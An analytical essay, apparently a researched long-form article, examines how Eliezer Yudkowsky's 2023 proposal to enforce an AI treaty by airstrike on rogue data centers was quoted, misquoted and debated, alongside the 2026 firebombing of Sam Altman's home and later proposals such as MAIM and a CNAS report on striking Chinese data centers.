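Moreno-Gama's document resembles a law in some ways. He titled part of it a last warning, and he told Altman what to do if Altman survived. But anyone can announce a rule and a penalty, as a legislature does. If private citizens may enforce their own rules, an executive would have to satisfy one person who wants AI stopped, another who wants it sped up because it might cure their illness, and any number of others who have not yet announced themselves. Nobody could obey all these demands or even find out what they are. Under Yudkowsky's treaty, Altman would have one rule to follow, not to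 build superintelligence, and he could avoid the penalty by following it. Yudkowsky writes that he wants Altman to have no fear of violence beyond that, "nor fire in the night."

Ordinary politics depends on this distinction between state force and private violence. People can support prison sentences for drug dealers without asking their neighbors to lock dealers in a basement, and can support the death penalty without having to defend lynching. Mauro Lubrano, who studies anti-technology extremism at the University of Bath, made a related distinction when he told Goldman that people too easily conflate groups that want to destroy technology violently with those that want regulation or a pause.

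Another commenter agreed that predictable punishment is better than vigilantism, but denied that states always punish predictably or that private people who use force are always vigilantes. When Parliament took up arms against Charles I in the 1640s, it claimed to be defending rules that the king had broken. States also often commit arbitrary violence. The commenter is right, and Yudkowsky concedes part of the point by limiting his description to a "high-functioning ideal state." The objection weakens any claim that whatever governments do is legitimate, and it gives a country outside the treaty grounds to ask who made the rule it is supposed to obey. But it does not justify the firebombing, because the attacker did not represent a body like Parliament or enforce a rule that anyone else had agreed to.

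The distinction therefore means that support for the airstrike proposal can't be treated as support for the firebomb attack on Altman. It doesn't make an airstrike right, and an opponent can still reject both. An airstrike would still kill the people in the data center, and the objections about nuclear escalation and countries that never signed the agreement would be just as strong.

### Taunts

Some people online went beyond arguing that believers in AI extinction risk should logically be violent and dared them to act. In thezvi's collection, one user asked Holly Elmore, "why don't you go bomb a data center?" if stopping AI mattered so much to her. Another said people who feared extinction but refused to use violence were cowards who "believe in nothing." A third told them to have the courage of their convictions or shut up.

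The question to Elmore has the same target as the airstrike sentence, but the attacker is a private activist instead of an alliance of governments. Whether or not the user had the op-ed in mind, that change turns Yudkowsky's proposal into a crime. It also leaves advocates without an acceptable answer, since Elmore would look like a terrorist if she said yes and a fraud if she said no. thezvi pointed out that the taunters overlook people who only want to do what is both moral and effective.

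Yudkowsky wrote that accelerationists who behave this way expect to gain from an attack, since violence would discredit his side. He advised young readers to conclude that nobody would taunt them into doing something that would really hurt the person taunting. The advice is sound, but he was speculating about the motive when he guessed that "some part of their brain" had weighed the consequences and found them acceptable. Most of the posts look more like attempts to catch an opponent in a contradiction, by people who didn't expect anyone to act. Such posts are still reckless when the audience may include someone in Moreno-Gama's condition. Many of these critics are also doing what they accuse doomers of doing, saying things that an unstable listener might act on.

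He did not blame accelerationists in general. Some had objected to the taunts, and he called the culprits bad apples, "not a bad barrel." thezvi quotes one of the objectors, a user called Teortaxes, who described the taunts as a bad-faith attempt to provoke a mistake and thought the people who wanted to slow AI were holding up well.

### Causes and blame

Critics can argue that AI safety advocates' warnings cause violence without claiming that the advocates secretly favor it. People sometimes call this "stochastic terrorism," meaning speech that makes violence by some unknown listener likely without calling for it. A user called Tenobrus, whom both Yudkowsky and thezvi cite with approval, dismissed the term as unfalsifiable. He wrote that Democrats had used it against Republicans who criticized Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, and that the right had used it against protests over immigration enforcement.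 Someone answered with the line attributed to Henry II before his knights murdered Thomas Becket, "who will rid me of this troublesome priest." Tenobrus replied that Henry's line was straightforward incitement.

He was right to separate the two. Henry's knights had reason to think the king wanted Becket dead, and the airstrike sentence gives readers no similar reason to think Yudkowsky wants Altman dead. But "unfalsifiable" is too strong, because researchers could in principle compare how often people commit violence after hearing different kinds of messages. One attack by a man whose lawyer says he was psychotic can't settle whether warnings about AI cause violence. Millions of people have heard that AI might kill everyone, and nearly all of them have done nothing violent about it.

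The charge can be made more carefully, without the word terrorism. Tech Policy Press published an argument that fear of the end times can lead people to do things they otherwise wouldn't. Its main historical example is Ted Kaczynski, the Unabomber, who mailed bombs for nearly 20 years because he thought modern technology was heading for disaster. Weiss-Blatt cites a more recent case. Late in 2025, a cofounder of Stop AI reportedly assaulted a colleague and then disappeared, and OpenAI told staff to shelter in place after callers warned police that he was threatening to murder people at its offices. Techdirt's *Radicalized Anti-AI Activist Should Be A Wake Up Call For Doomer Rhetoric* reports that he had defended almost any action he took on the grounds that OpenAI was going to kill "every living thing on earth." This is better evidence for the charge than the book's title, because an activist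 himself cited the belief in extinction as a justification. Stop AI says it removed him in 2025.

Robert Wright, a journalist who writes about AI and politics, distinguished between contributing to violence and being to blame for it. He wrote in his newsletter that speakers are not morally responsible when a listener does something they neither supported nor meant to encourage, and that holding them legally responsible would threaten liberal democracy. But he thought it was legitimate to ask whether certain kinds of speech make terrible acts more likely, since conscientious people could then choose their words better. He also allowed that some legal speech might turn out to deserve moral condemnation, which is hard to reconcile with his claim that speakers are not morally responsible for acts they didn't intend. A speaker who knows that a phrase tends to set off violence, and could make the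 same point without it, does something wrong by using it.

One reader of thezvi's post compared the speakers to drunk drivers, who go to jail for deaths they never intended because the deaths were foreseeable. But a drunk driver hits someone directly, while a warning about AI leads to a firebombing only if another person decides to commit a crime. The warning may also be true and important enough to be worth some risk. Yudkowsky makes this last point, writing that speech about serious matters shouldn't be "held hostage to the whim of any madman." He accepts that leaders have a duty to ask their followers to stay peaceful, but thinks no one can reasonably ask much more of them.

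thezvi asked for somewhat more. He urged people worried about AI to stop calling lab employees murderers or evil, and to stop saying that the companies had brought violence on themselves, even if they thought it was accurate. He saw nothing wrong with "if anyone builds it, everyone dies," which states a consequence and doesn't accuse anyone. By that standard the airstrike sentence is acceptable too. It states a policy, names no person or company, and is addressed to governments. One could still argue that talk of destroying data centers puts a picture in people's heads that the word "treaty" doesn't remove, particularly after three years of headlines that left the treaty out. In that case, some of the responsibility would belong to the people who shortened the sentence.

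Wright also asked why the search for causes should stop at doomers. He suggested that people who fear AI may become desperate when they see the industry blocking peaceful remedies. His example was Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, who gave $50 million to a political group that opposes AI regulation. Wright didn't hold Brockman responsible for the firebombing, but he saw no reason to consider Yudkowsky's arguments a bigger cause than the impression that money was keeping them from a fair hearing. Altman himself first suspected an unflattering article in The New Yorker. With that article in mind, he wrote on the night after the attack that he had underestimated "the power of words and narratives." He later said he regretted his choice of words.

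All of these are guesses about one man's mind, and the evidence for each is thin. The other attack that commentators discussed that month supports the charge against AI safety even less. A few days before the firebombing, someone fired 13 rounds at the home of an Indianapolis city councilor who had supported a local data center, and left a note that read "no data centers." It is the only one of these incidents in which the attacker is known to have mentioned data centers, and the note didn't mention extinction, superintelligence or a treaty.

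## The author's clarifications, 2023 to 2026

On February 10, 2023, nearly seven weeks before the op-ed, Yudkowsky complained on Twitter that people were falsely claiming that AI alignment researchers advocate violence. When some readers accused him of contradicting himself, he answered that by "violence" he meant individuals starting to use force. He wrote that he would wholeheartedly back an international treaty against large training runs, and that he already favored, in principle, using police or even the military to shut down laboratories working on superpathogens. He was therefore already distinguishing state force from private violence before he wrote the airstrike sentence, and did not invent the distinction to excuse it.

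### March 30: law and violence

The day after the op-ed appeared, Yudkowsky answered people who had described it as a call for violence and explained why he had been so blunt. He wrote that Orwell thought totalitarian governments used vague phrases for mass graves so that the public would support brutal policies without asking whether they were worth it. He also wrote that Heinlein thought citizens who carry no gun should not feel morally superior to the police and soldiers who protect them. Yudkowsky took from both that anyone who proposes a law should be open about the force needed to enforce it, and he complained that his critics were punishing him for that openness.

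His example was zoning. He thinks rules that block new housing are wrong, and that they rest on force like every other law, but he doesn't endorse shooting a city councilor who enforces them. In his view, the shooter couldn't excuse the act by claiming that the councilor was the violent one. A similar attack happened three years later, when someone fired at a councilor's home in Indianapolis over a data center.

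He conceded that lawful force can be wrong and that unlawful force is sometimes defensible. He wrote that one can "make a case for John Brown," the abolitionist who raided a federal armory in 1859 to start a slave revolt. Critics can therefore ask why private violence might have been right against slavery but not against human extinction. He didn't answer this in the March 30 posts. His main answer came in 2026, when he argued that attacking one executive or company would not stop AI.

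### March 31: nuclear weapons and non-signatories

Yudkowsky also corrected the misreading that his piece in TIME had suggested nuclear strikes on countries that refuse to join an agreement. By "risk of nuclear exchange" he meant nuclear retaliation for a conventional strike. He still supported the taboo against using nuclear weapons first, and saw no reason to drop it just because "first use of GPU farms" would also be forbidden.

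In the same post, Yudkowsky confirmed the part of his proposal that many critics found most alarming. He said that if a country that hasn't signed the agreement is building a data center that might kill everyone, other countries should be willing to destroy it preemptively, even if that country has nuclear weapons and threatens to use them in response. Pirate Wires had included this in a mocking list of his demands, as airstrikes on "any country" that tries to build new GPU clusters, "including any nuclear power." That summary left out the agreement and made the country the target instead of the data center, but it correctly included nuclear powers.

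He agreed with critics that striking a non-signatory would be extraordinary, but he wanted it anyway. He wrote that the plan would be impossible if every country had to sign voluntarily, but that a coalition willing to act against outsiders might survive even if Russia refused to join. In his view, the plan depends on force against non-signatories, so someone who likes the treaty but would leave outsiders alone is supporting a different policy.

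He also didn't expect any of it to happen. He called the strike a horrible last resort and wrote that he had spent twenty years trying to create other options. He expected everyone to die, though he allowed that people might one day realize this and decide otherwise. This is a reasonable reply to anyone who thinks he is eager for a war. But it makes the decision to publish the sentence in a national magazine harder to defend, because a policy no government will adopt deters nobody, and the sentence could still lose his allies support.

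By April 2, someone had cited one of his tweets in a Community Note, a correction that Twitter users write for a misleading post. The note, which Birdwatch Archive (2023) preserves, explains that the op-ed proposes international treaties but "does not call for nuclear strikes." It also wrongly describes the op-ed as being about research by Facebook and its AI scientist Yann LeCun, though the op-ed mentions neither.

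### Why announce an airstrike in advance

On March 31, Yudkowsky argued for being explicit about the use of force because misunderstandings can start wars. Suppose the United Kingdom, the United States and China come to believe that large training runs might kill everyone. Russia then starts building a large cluster and promises to answer any attack on it with nuclear weapons. The three countries would strike anyway, because they think leaving the cluster alone is even more dangerous. If Russia doesn't realize this, it may expect its threat to deter them and keep building. The result would be a nuclear war that Russia could have avoided by not building the cluster.

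Suppose, for illustration, that the finished cluster is worth 1 unit to Russia if the allies tolerate it, and that a strike would leave Russia 4 units worse off. Russia would then expect to gain from building only if it thought the chance of a strike was below one in five. If the allies are certain to strike but Russia thinks the chance is one in ten, it will build. A clear announcement doesn't change what the allies will do, but it can raise Russia's estimate above one in five before construction starts.

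Yudkowsky added that the allies should be just as explicit if they were wrong and the cluster was harmless. This follows, since governments act on what they believe. It is also disturbing, because sincere but mistaken allies could end up in a nuclear war over harmless computers. Being clear about the threat would make that less likely but wouldn't rule it out.

The argument is good advice for a government that has decided to strike, but it is a weaker reason for a private citizen to write about airstrikes in 2023, when no government had adopted the policy and Russia had no threat to misjudge.

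His historical argument is also less reliable. In 2023 he wrote that both world wars started because military commitments were unclear. In his 2026 essay, *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, he was more careful, citing "one historical view" that Hitler read Britain's warnings about Poland himself and mistook their diplomatic politeness for a willingness to give way. A commenter called this inaccurate. Hitler did consult his foreign minister, Joachim von Ribbentrop, who was convinced that the British were bluffing. Ribbentrop also had the German embassy in London supply translations from newspapers that favored appeasement, which made the British public look less willing to fight than it was.

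If the commenter is right, the problem in 1939 was that Germany didn't believe Britain, and plainer wording might not have helped. titotal objected to the op-ed on similar grounds, arguing that a nuclear power may understand the threat but assume it is a bluff. Yudkowsky's other example suits his argument better, because Saddam Hussein apparently misunderstood how other countries would respond to his invasion of Kuwait in 1990.

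### The podcast remark and the retraction

In a February 2023 episode of Bankless, a cryptocurrency podcast, Yudkowsky had himself talked about using nuclear weapons to enforce a limit on AI. MIRI posted a transcript on March 14, fifteen days before the op-ed.

One of the hosts asked why countries couldn't agree to be careful with AI, given that they had so far avoided destroying the world with nuclear weapons. Yudkowsky said AI was much harder. He compared it to a world where piling up enough laundry detergent in one place would kill everyone, but smaller piles produced gold and nobody could calculate the fatal amount. He then asked what "the winning world" would look like, and how the United States and China could ever come to sign a treaty that committed them both to "use nuclear weapons against Russia" if Russia built too big a cluster.

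In context, he was using the treaty to show how far away a political solution was. Later in the interview he said that anyone hoping for such a solution had not understood the technical problem. But he did describe a world that survives AI, in which two governments had promised to use nuclear weapons over a computing cluster.

He retracted the remark on Twitter on April 1, 2023, the day after he denied that the op-ed proposed nuclear strikes. The date comes from the post's number, which encodes the time of posting. He wrote that he hadn't remembered saying it. He explained that he had been speaking off the cuff and trying to picture a world that had survived, without working out a policy for getting there, and that at the time he thought any such policy was hopeless. He did not endorse the nuclear treaty as a goal. He agreed that the remark "wasn't good to say," and wrote that he would "recant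 and apologize for that phrasing and example."

His retraction was a good one. He admitted making the remark, explained how it happened and withdrew it within days of publishing a serious proposal that differed from it. In the 2026 essay, though, he lists "nuking datacenters" as a fabricated quotation and doesn't mention the podcast. He is right that the remark doesn't contain those two words and that the op-ed doesn't propose this. But a listener who concluded from the Bankless podcast that he had imagined nuclear enforcement was not inventing this. If anything, using nuclear weapons "against Russia" is broader than using them on a data center.

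One of the essay's readers quoted the podcast remark in the comments. Someone replied that it was disingenuous to leave out the retraction, and the first reader added it. Another commenter argued that Yudkowsky had only meant that countries should be willing to use nuclear weapons. This does little to help Yudkowsky, because a promise to use a weapon under a stated condition is still a proposal about using it, and the airstrike sentence has the same form.

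An opponent can therefore truthfully write that Yudkowsky once imagined a treaty backed by nuclear weapons and soon apologized for it. The claim is misleading if it leaves out the apology, and false if it attributes the idea to the op-ed. Yudkowsky could have avoided some of the trouble by including the podcast in his own account. The copy of the op-ed on the Effective Altruism Forum includes the March 30 and March 31 posts but not the retraction. Someone who reads only that copy and the 2026 essay would conclude that opponents had invented the nuclear version.

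In the essay, Yudkowsky insists on conventional weapons. He calls the taboo against the first use of nuclear weapons one of the great triumphs since the Second World War, and writes that even after diplomacy has completely failed, a conventional missile "will do quite well." One commenter disagreed, writing that states should launch all their nuclear weapons at data centers if a rogue AI had escaped and was about to destroy humanity. Yudkowsky proposes acting long before that point.

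### The book and the draft treaty

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* still includes airstrikes in its plan. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine that the major powers have agreed to stop, but another nuclear power considers the danger nonsense and starts building a large data center. The others ask it not to and explain that they are afraid for their own lives. If it continues, they destroy the site by cyberattack, sabotage or conventional airstrike, even if it threatens to respond with nuclear weapons. The request, the alternatives to bombing and the word "conventional" were not in the op-ed, but the book keeps the most disputed part of the proposal, an attack on a nuclear-armed country that never signed the agreement.

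The draft treaty on the book's website uses the less vivid term "military action" where the op-ed said "airstrike." Article XII allows military action against members and non-members, and MIRI's 2026 summary of its draft agreement adds requirements about evidence and about trying other measures first, which are improvements. The new wording is harder to count as an improvement. It gives opponents less to quote, but "airstrike" is the better word by the standard that Yudkowsky took from Orwell. Military action can include an airstrike, a naval blockade or a raid by soldiers, so the treaty permits at least as much force as the op-ed did.

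The meaning of "rogue data center" has changed more. In 2023, Yudkowsky wanted to shut down all the large GPU clusters. In the 2026 essay, he says the draft treaty would gather the expensive chips used to train and run large AIs into a limited number of data centers, where people could use them only under international supervision. Some large AI data centers would therefore operate legally, and a rogue one would be a site outside the supervised system. "Bomb the data centers" is an even less accurate summary of this plan than it was of the op-ed, which it also summarized poorly.

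### The 2026 essay: North Korea and "bombing datacenters"

In Yudkowsky's 2026 example, North Korea, which he says has about 50 nuclear bombs, steals chips and builds an unmonitored data center. He says diplomats should tell North Korea that it is terrifying the United States and China, and that they will destroy the site with conventional weapons if it isn't shut down. If diplomacy fails, the two countries should carry out the threat. He doubts that North Korea would respond with nuclear weapons, since "that wouldn't end well for them," but he would not let the possibility stop the strike.

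The policy is the same as in 2023, but the North Korean example is easier to defend than the earlier Russian one. Russia was certain to retaliate, and he didn't suggest that it had stolen anything. North Korea is far weaker and has taken chips that the treaty was supposed to control. His reason for expecting North Korea to back down is also less reassuring when applied to a country with thousands of warheads, which could destroy its attackers too. The Russian example is therefore still the harder test of the proposal.

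In the essay he also answers people who had asked why he mentioned airstrikes at all. Some treaties exist only on paper, and he wanted to make clear that this one would need real enforcement. He also thought that if he had left enforcement out, the same critics would have dismissed him for not realizing that somebody might have to enforce "his pretty treaty." He repeats that the great powers would have to make their intentions plain to one another and to non-signatories.

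Yudkowsky was probably right about the critics. Andreessen and Haldar both attacked restrictions on AI by describing what enforcement would involve, and this would have been easier if he had seemed to have overlooked enforcement. That was a reason to mention force, but he could have done so in a sentence that was harder to misuse. He writes one in the essay, when he describes his position as "the allies might have to airstrike a datacenter if diplomacy failed." It is only two words longer than the original, and it identifies who would act and what would have to happen first.

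His angriest complaint is about "bombing datacenters," which he calls a fabricated quotation and a lie by some accelerationists. He is correct that the op-ed never uses the word "bomb," so anyone who quotes the phrase as his has misquoted him. In the essay, however, he doesn't name anyone who did, and many of the early versions, including the Pirate Wires title, were paraphrases. Destroying a building by airstrike normally means bombing it. A commentator who defended the op-ed in 2023 also wrote about being willing "to bomb a data center."

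A fair paraphrase keeps the treaty, the violation and the governments. Yudkowsky reports that when he objects to versions that omit them, people tell him there is no important difference, and he replies, "If it is worth it to you to lie about, it must be important." That is a good answer to someone who has seen the original and keeps using the false quotation, since the accurate one is only nine words long. But it is unfair to people who shortened the sentence out of haste, as several journalists and at least one person who shared his fears did in the first week.

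Yudkowsky also denies that his plain wording was a disguised incitement to unlawful violence. In a debate with Shapira after the attack on Altman's property, John Alioto, an AI engineer who had worked at Microsoft and Google, argued that the wording itself was violent rhetoric and had helped create the moment. Showing that Yudkowsky meant action by governments doesn't fully answer this charge, because rhetoric can have effects that its author didn't intend. Shapira asked whether Yudkowsky was "just clarifying" how any strictly enforced global treaty has to work. Yudkowsky's own claim in 2023 was weaker, since he agreed that most treaties bind only the countries that sign them.

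### Is the sentence clear on its own?

Yudkowsky writes in the essay that his phrasing is clear "even when quoted out of context," if people quote it accurately. He thought it should be obvious that he meant state-sanctioned force to protect "a previously successful ban," not "some guy with a truck bomb" attacking one data center while all the others kept running.

He is right about the truck bomb. Even a reader who sees only "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike" should understand that he means armed forces, because private citizens don't carry out airstrikes.

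Those nine words, however, do not mention a ban, a treaty or a country outside the treaty. "Rogue" suggests that someone broke a rule, but readers have to guess which one. AI Magazine's article gave the impression that the AI itself had escaped control, and a participant in the first forum discussion thought of a reckless private group or a terrorist cell. Neither had an obvious reason to distort the proposal. The full 38-word sentence mentions "a country outside the agreement" and a violated moratorium, so quoting all of it would have prevented both mistakes.

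Some people thought Yudkowsky was calling for nuclear strikes even when they had the full passage. He claimed on March 31 that the intended meaning was immediately obvious to anyone who hadn't been told to see something else. A LessWrong user who shared that post disagreed, writing that some readers there had apparently read the passage quickly and come away with the nuclear interpretation on their own. A critic on the Effective Altruism Forum decided only "upon reading it again" that Yudkowsky more likely meant conventional bombing. VICE made the same mistake in an article that printed his whole sentence.

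## Whether the clarifications changed how he was quoted

On September 4, 2026, nearly five months after Yudkowsky published *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, Futurism quoted the airstrike sentence in an article about someone else's ideas for stopping Chinese AI. Wilkins (2026), in *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes*, wrote that in 2023 Yudkowsky had suggested countries needed to be ready to "destroy a rogue data center by airstrike." The quotation is accurate, and readers could tell that countries would carry out the strike. But Wilkins left out the treaty and everything Yudkowsky had since said about the sentence.

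One reader of a repost of the article defended Yudkowsky, pointing out that he hadn't singled out China. The reader described the strike as a possible future measure against a data center that had become dangerous to humanity, but also left out the treaty.

An exact quotation can also mislead because of its context. Manifold is a site where people bet play money on future events. Its question *Will any data center be attacked to oppose AI development by 2030?* quotes all nine words correctly, followed by "Is this going to happen?" But the question resolves to "yes" if anyone deliberately attacks a data center to oppose AI development, even if guards stop the attackers after they break in. The bets implied an 89% chance of such an attack, but that estimate has little to do with whether governments will enforce a treaty.

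Three more uses date from 2025 to mid-2026. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion of *On the Rationality of Deterring ASI* (artificial superintelligence) quoted the full sentence, including the "country outside the agreement." *The Loom to the Data Center* (2026), a summary of a newsletter article, appeared the day before Yudkowsky's 2026 essay. It attributes to him the argument that bombing data centers might be necessary to stop "a rogue superintelligence from emerging," which applies "rogue" to the AI instead of the data center. A reader of the newsletter Human Progress wrote that Yudkowsky wanted nations to be willing to bomb data centers and accept a higher risk of nuclear conflict. This is fair, except that it omits the treaty and the word "rogue."

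### Fifteen uses compared

The table compares these six uses with nine earlier ones. All fifteen connect Yudkowsky, by name or by a link, with an attack on data centers. The first period ends on March 31, 2023, when he explained what he had meant about nuclear weapons, and the second ends with his essay of April 13, 2026. For articles about the op-ed, the row describes the headline and opening lines, since several outlets quoted him in full further down. For everything else, it describes the passage about his proposal. "Exact" means that the words in quotation marks are his, even if they are only part of the sentence. A use counts as naming a state if it describes countries, governments or armed forces as the attackers.

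| Period | Date | Use | Wording | Treaty | "Rogue" | Names a state | Adds nuclear attack or war | Cites a clarification |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | Mar 29, 2023 | jacquesthibs | Exact | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| First | Mar 30, 2023 | titotal | Exact | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| First | Late Mar 2023 | Data Center Dynamics | Shortened | "Ban" only | Yes | No | No | No |
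| First | By Mar 31, 2023 | VICE | Shortened | No | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| First or second | Spring 2023 | Futurism | Shortened | No | No | No | No | No |
| First or second | Spring 2023 | AI Magazine | Shortened | No | Yes | No | No | No |
| First or second | Spring 2023 | Pirate Wires | Shortened | No | No | No | No | No |
| Second | Jun 6, 2023 | Andreessen | Shortened | No | No | Yes | Yes | No |
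| Second | 2025 | Commenter on *On the Rationality of Deterring ASI* | Exact | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Second | By Nov 2025 | Manifold | Exact | No | Yes | No | No | No |
| Second | Mar 2026 | Thompson | Shortened | No | No | No | No | No |
| Second | Apr 12, 2026 | *The Loom to the Data Center* | Shortened | No | Of the AI | No | No | No |
| Second or third | Dec 2025 to Jul 2026 | Reader of Human Progress | Shortened | No | No | Yes | No | No |
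| Third | Sep 4, 2026 | Wilkins | Exact | No | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Third | Sep 2026 | Reader of the reposted article | Exact | No | Yes | Yes | No | No |

Six of the fifteen sources quote Yudkowsky exactly, and nine shorten his words. Eight call the data center "rogue," eight name a state, and only three mention the treaty. Two add a mention of nuclear attacks or nuclear war. None of the sources cites a clarification, although at least eight sources appeared more than two months after March 31, 2023.

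The table contains no clear case of an invented quotation. The closest is a later reply by the Human Progress reader, which put "We should bomb datacenters to prevent it" in quotation marks, apparently to summarize the policy. Yudkowsky may be right that some people invented quotations, but in this sample the usual fault is leaving things out.

The treaty appears in two of the four uses from the first period, one of the five from the second, and neither of the two from the third, nor in any of the four that could belong to more than one period. All three uses that mention it come from forums where people who worry about AI write, and each quotes the whole 38-word sentence. Exact quotation rose from two of the four uses in the first period to both uses in the third. With so few cases, a couple of different choices could reverse either pattern.

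Futurism is the only outlet that appears twice in the table, and its second version is better because it keeps "rogue" and specifies who would act. The clarifications may have had some effect, but the two versions aren't really comparable. The first was a headline for a 2023 article about Yudkowsky, whereas Wilkins mentioned him in a parenthesis in the later article.

The table omits four descriptions of the op-ed because they mention force but not an attack on data centers. Two of them, from Fox News in March 2023 and the X user phrygian in April 2026, wrongly described Yudkowsky as supporting the use of nuclear weapons, so that error did not end in 2023. The other two, from Fox News Radio and Dodds, mentioned the international agreements or the worldwide ban, so some sources outside the forums did explain what the force was for.

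A hand-picked sample like this can show that people kept shortening the sentence after the clarifications. thezvi, who is on Yudkowsky's side, had the same impression in April 2026, when he wrote that bad-faith attacks over the op-ed continued "even now." The sample can't show how common the short version was in any period, because a search for talk of bombing data centers mostly finds the short version and can easily miss an article that carefully described a treaty and its enforcement. Measuring a change would require a random sample of mentions from each period, and even a real change might have another cause, such as the spread of warnings about AI or the attack on Altman's home.

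### Why the short version lasted

The simplest explanation is that few people saw the clarifications. The op-ed appeared in a national magazine, while Yudkowsky posted his first clarifications on Twitter. A few people passed them on, but a writer who wasn't looking for them was unlikely to see them.

This could explain why some people kept believing that he proposed nuclear strikes. It doesn't explain why people left out the treaty, which was in the op-ed from the start. Andreessen linked to the op-ed and VICE printed the whole passage, so neither needed a later post to learn about the treaty.

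The short version is also much easier to repeat. The Human Progress reader first mentioned nations, bombing and nuclear risk, but by the next reply mentioned only the bombing, though nobody had misinformed the reader in between. Another participant in the exchange, who wanted AI introduced very carefully, wrote that bombing "databases" should always be an option, as with Iran's nuclear program. He supported bombing, but he too left out every condition Yudkowsky had set.

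People sometimes allude to the proposal just by naming Yudkowsky. In a social network post written no later than March 2026, Ryabitsev-Prime said that if armed forces use a language model, the data centers hosting it become legitimate military targets. The argument is about the laws of war and doesn't involve superintelligence or a treaty. Someone replied, "Mr. Yudkowsky, you won't fool me! Please log in!" The joke works only if readers already associate him with attacks on data centers in general.

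Self-interest is a poor explanation for which sources in the table as a whole shortened the sentence. Opponents of regulation such as Andreessen had an obvious reason to prefer the short version, since a proposal to bomb data centers sounds worse than a proposal to enforce a treaty. But Thompson and AI Magazine shortened it without apparent hostility to Yudkowsky, and titotal and jacquesthibs quoted it in full although they opposed the proposal.

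Yudkowsky also never withdrew the core of the proposal, conventional strikes on countries that hadn't signed. A critic who read every clarification could still truthfully write that he wants governments to bomb data centers. The Human Progress reader thought the proposal should have been "a career-ending argument," and Yudkowsky's later clarifications would give that reader little reason to reconsider.

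Clarifications can correct a mistake about what someone proposed, but they don't make the proposal more acceptable. If so, Yudkowsky's posts should have reduced the nuclear error but not the talk of bombing. Both nuclear errors in the table date from the first ten weeks, which fits this, but two cases are weak evidence, as phrygian's post shows.

### Deterrence without a treaty

Other people have since written about attacking data centers, and comparing the responses to their work with the responses to Yudkowsky's can roughly separate the effect of his wording from the effect of his proposal. The best-known example is *Superintelligence Strategy*, a 2025 paper by Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety; Eric Schmidt, former chief executive of Google; and Alexandr Wang, founder of the AI data company Scale AI.

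"Superintelligence Strategy" argues that the great powers are already in a standoff it calls Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the Cold War doctrine of mutual assured destruction. If one country tries to dominate the others by building superintelligence first, the paper argues, its rivals will sabotage the project. They might start by secretly degrading its training runs. If that fails, the paper says, "some leaders may contemplate kinetic attacks on datacenters," meaning physical attacks such as missile strikes, though it adds that these are "likely unnecessary." In dire circumstances, the conflict could spread to targets unrelated to AI.

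MAIM involves no treaty, and a country that feels threatened decides for itself when a rival's project has gone too far. In that respect MAIM is more permissive than the op-ed, which called for an international agreement before any bombing. It is more cautious in putting sabotage before missiles, and its wording is much milder. Yudkowsky told governments to "be willing to" strike, while the paper predicts what some leaders may consider.

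Policy researchers treated the idea as a theory to test. Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, restated the argument as three claims leading to two conclusions and examined the grounds for them. In the discussion of *On the Rationality of Deterring ASI*, one reader praised the paper's "surprising candor" about including missile strikes on data centers. By December 2025, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025), a Washington think tank, had featured an article on its website that listed military preemption against AGI as one position in the policy debate. The article complained that people too often reduced that debate to optimists against doomers.

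Participants in the same LessWrong discussion then considered why the op-ed had been received so badly. One, who works in Washington policy, was puzzled that AI safety people treated talk of force as a gaffe. In Washington, this person wrote, the gaffe would be to call something a major national security threat and then rule out using the military against it. Another replied that people had mocked Yudkowsky for it, and that some colleagues considered his mention of force one of the worst things anyone had ever done for AI policy. As evidence, these colleagues repeatedly cited Twitter threads in which opponents made fun of him. If that account is right, the mockery made some of his allies more reluctant to discuss enforcement.

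The commenter who quoted the airstrike sentence in full thought it wasn't very different from the escalation in the paper, but that Yudkowsky should have described the steps leading up to a strike, explained how countries might reach an agreement, and given officials more evidence than an abstract argument. The commenter also thought he was too confident of extinction, and that the strategy looks very different if the risk is 20% or even 50%. So even people willing to consider a strike objected partly to his presentation and partly to his premises.

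The paper's wording does not fully explain its calm reception. Delaney and the LessWrong commenters are specialists, and specialists had also discussed the op-ed calmly. titotal's post on the Effective Altruism Forum, for example, is as careful as anything written about MAIM.

### The proposal about China

A fairer comparison came in September 2026, when the general press covered a proposal about Chinese data centers by Jacob Stokes, who worked on national security in the Obama administration and is now deputy director of the Indo-Pacific Security Program at CNAS. CNAS published his report, *Superpowers and AGI*, on August 27. It assumes that AGI is imminent or already exists and examines what would follow for the United States and China. Its executive summary doesn't mention military strikes. It recommends that the United States open diplomatic channels with China about AI and "conduct a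 scenario exercise" on when and how it might intervene to stop China from developing AGI.

Stokes did discuss strikes as one form of intervention, along with diplomacy, espionage and cyberattacks. He considered what to do if China is about to reach AGI first or already has, and his options included striking before China gets there. Wilkins quotes him as saying that conventional munitions are enough to bomb a data center, but that doing so would cross "a major threshold" in U.S.-China relations. According to *Un ancien responsable de l'administration Obama estime qu'il est temps d'envisager des frappes militaires*, an article on a French technology site, Stokes warns in his report that strikes would be the most dangerous option and the most likely to lead to war.

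Stokes's purpose is almost the opposite of Yudkowsky's. Yudkowsky's op-ed proposed shutting down large clusters everywhere, including in the United States. Stokes is concerned with China reaching AGI before the United States, which would keep building in the scenario he describes. China could be sure of avoiding a strike in that scenario only by letting the United States reach AGI first, whereas under Yudkowsky's treaty it could avoid one by following a rule that bound both countries.

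Headlines shortened Stokes's proposal much as earlier ones had shortened Yudkowsky's. The Star's *US urged to consider military strikes to stop China achieving AGI first* (2026) kept the word "consider." So did Futurism's headline, but Wilkins opened by calling the proposal a "brilliant idea" to "simply bomb their data centers to smithereens." A week later, the technology site TechRadar ran Collins's *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI* (2026), which presented a contingency as a command, as the Pirate Wires title had in 2023. *Irrer Vorschlag* (2026), from the German site WinFuture, called the idea that the United States should bomb China's AGI data centers a "crazy proposal."

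The reader who defended Yudkowsky under the reposted Futurism article also looked for Stokes's quotations in the CNAS report, couldn't find them, and called them fake. Stokes had made at least one of the quoted remarks at an online event, so the press probably hadn't invented them.

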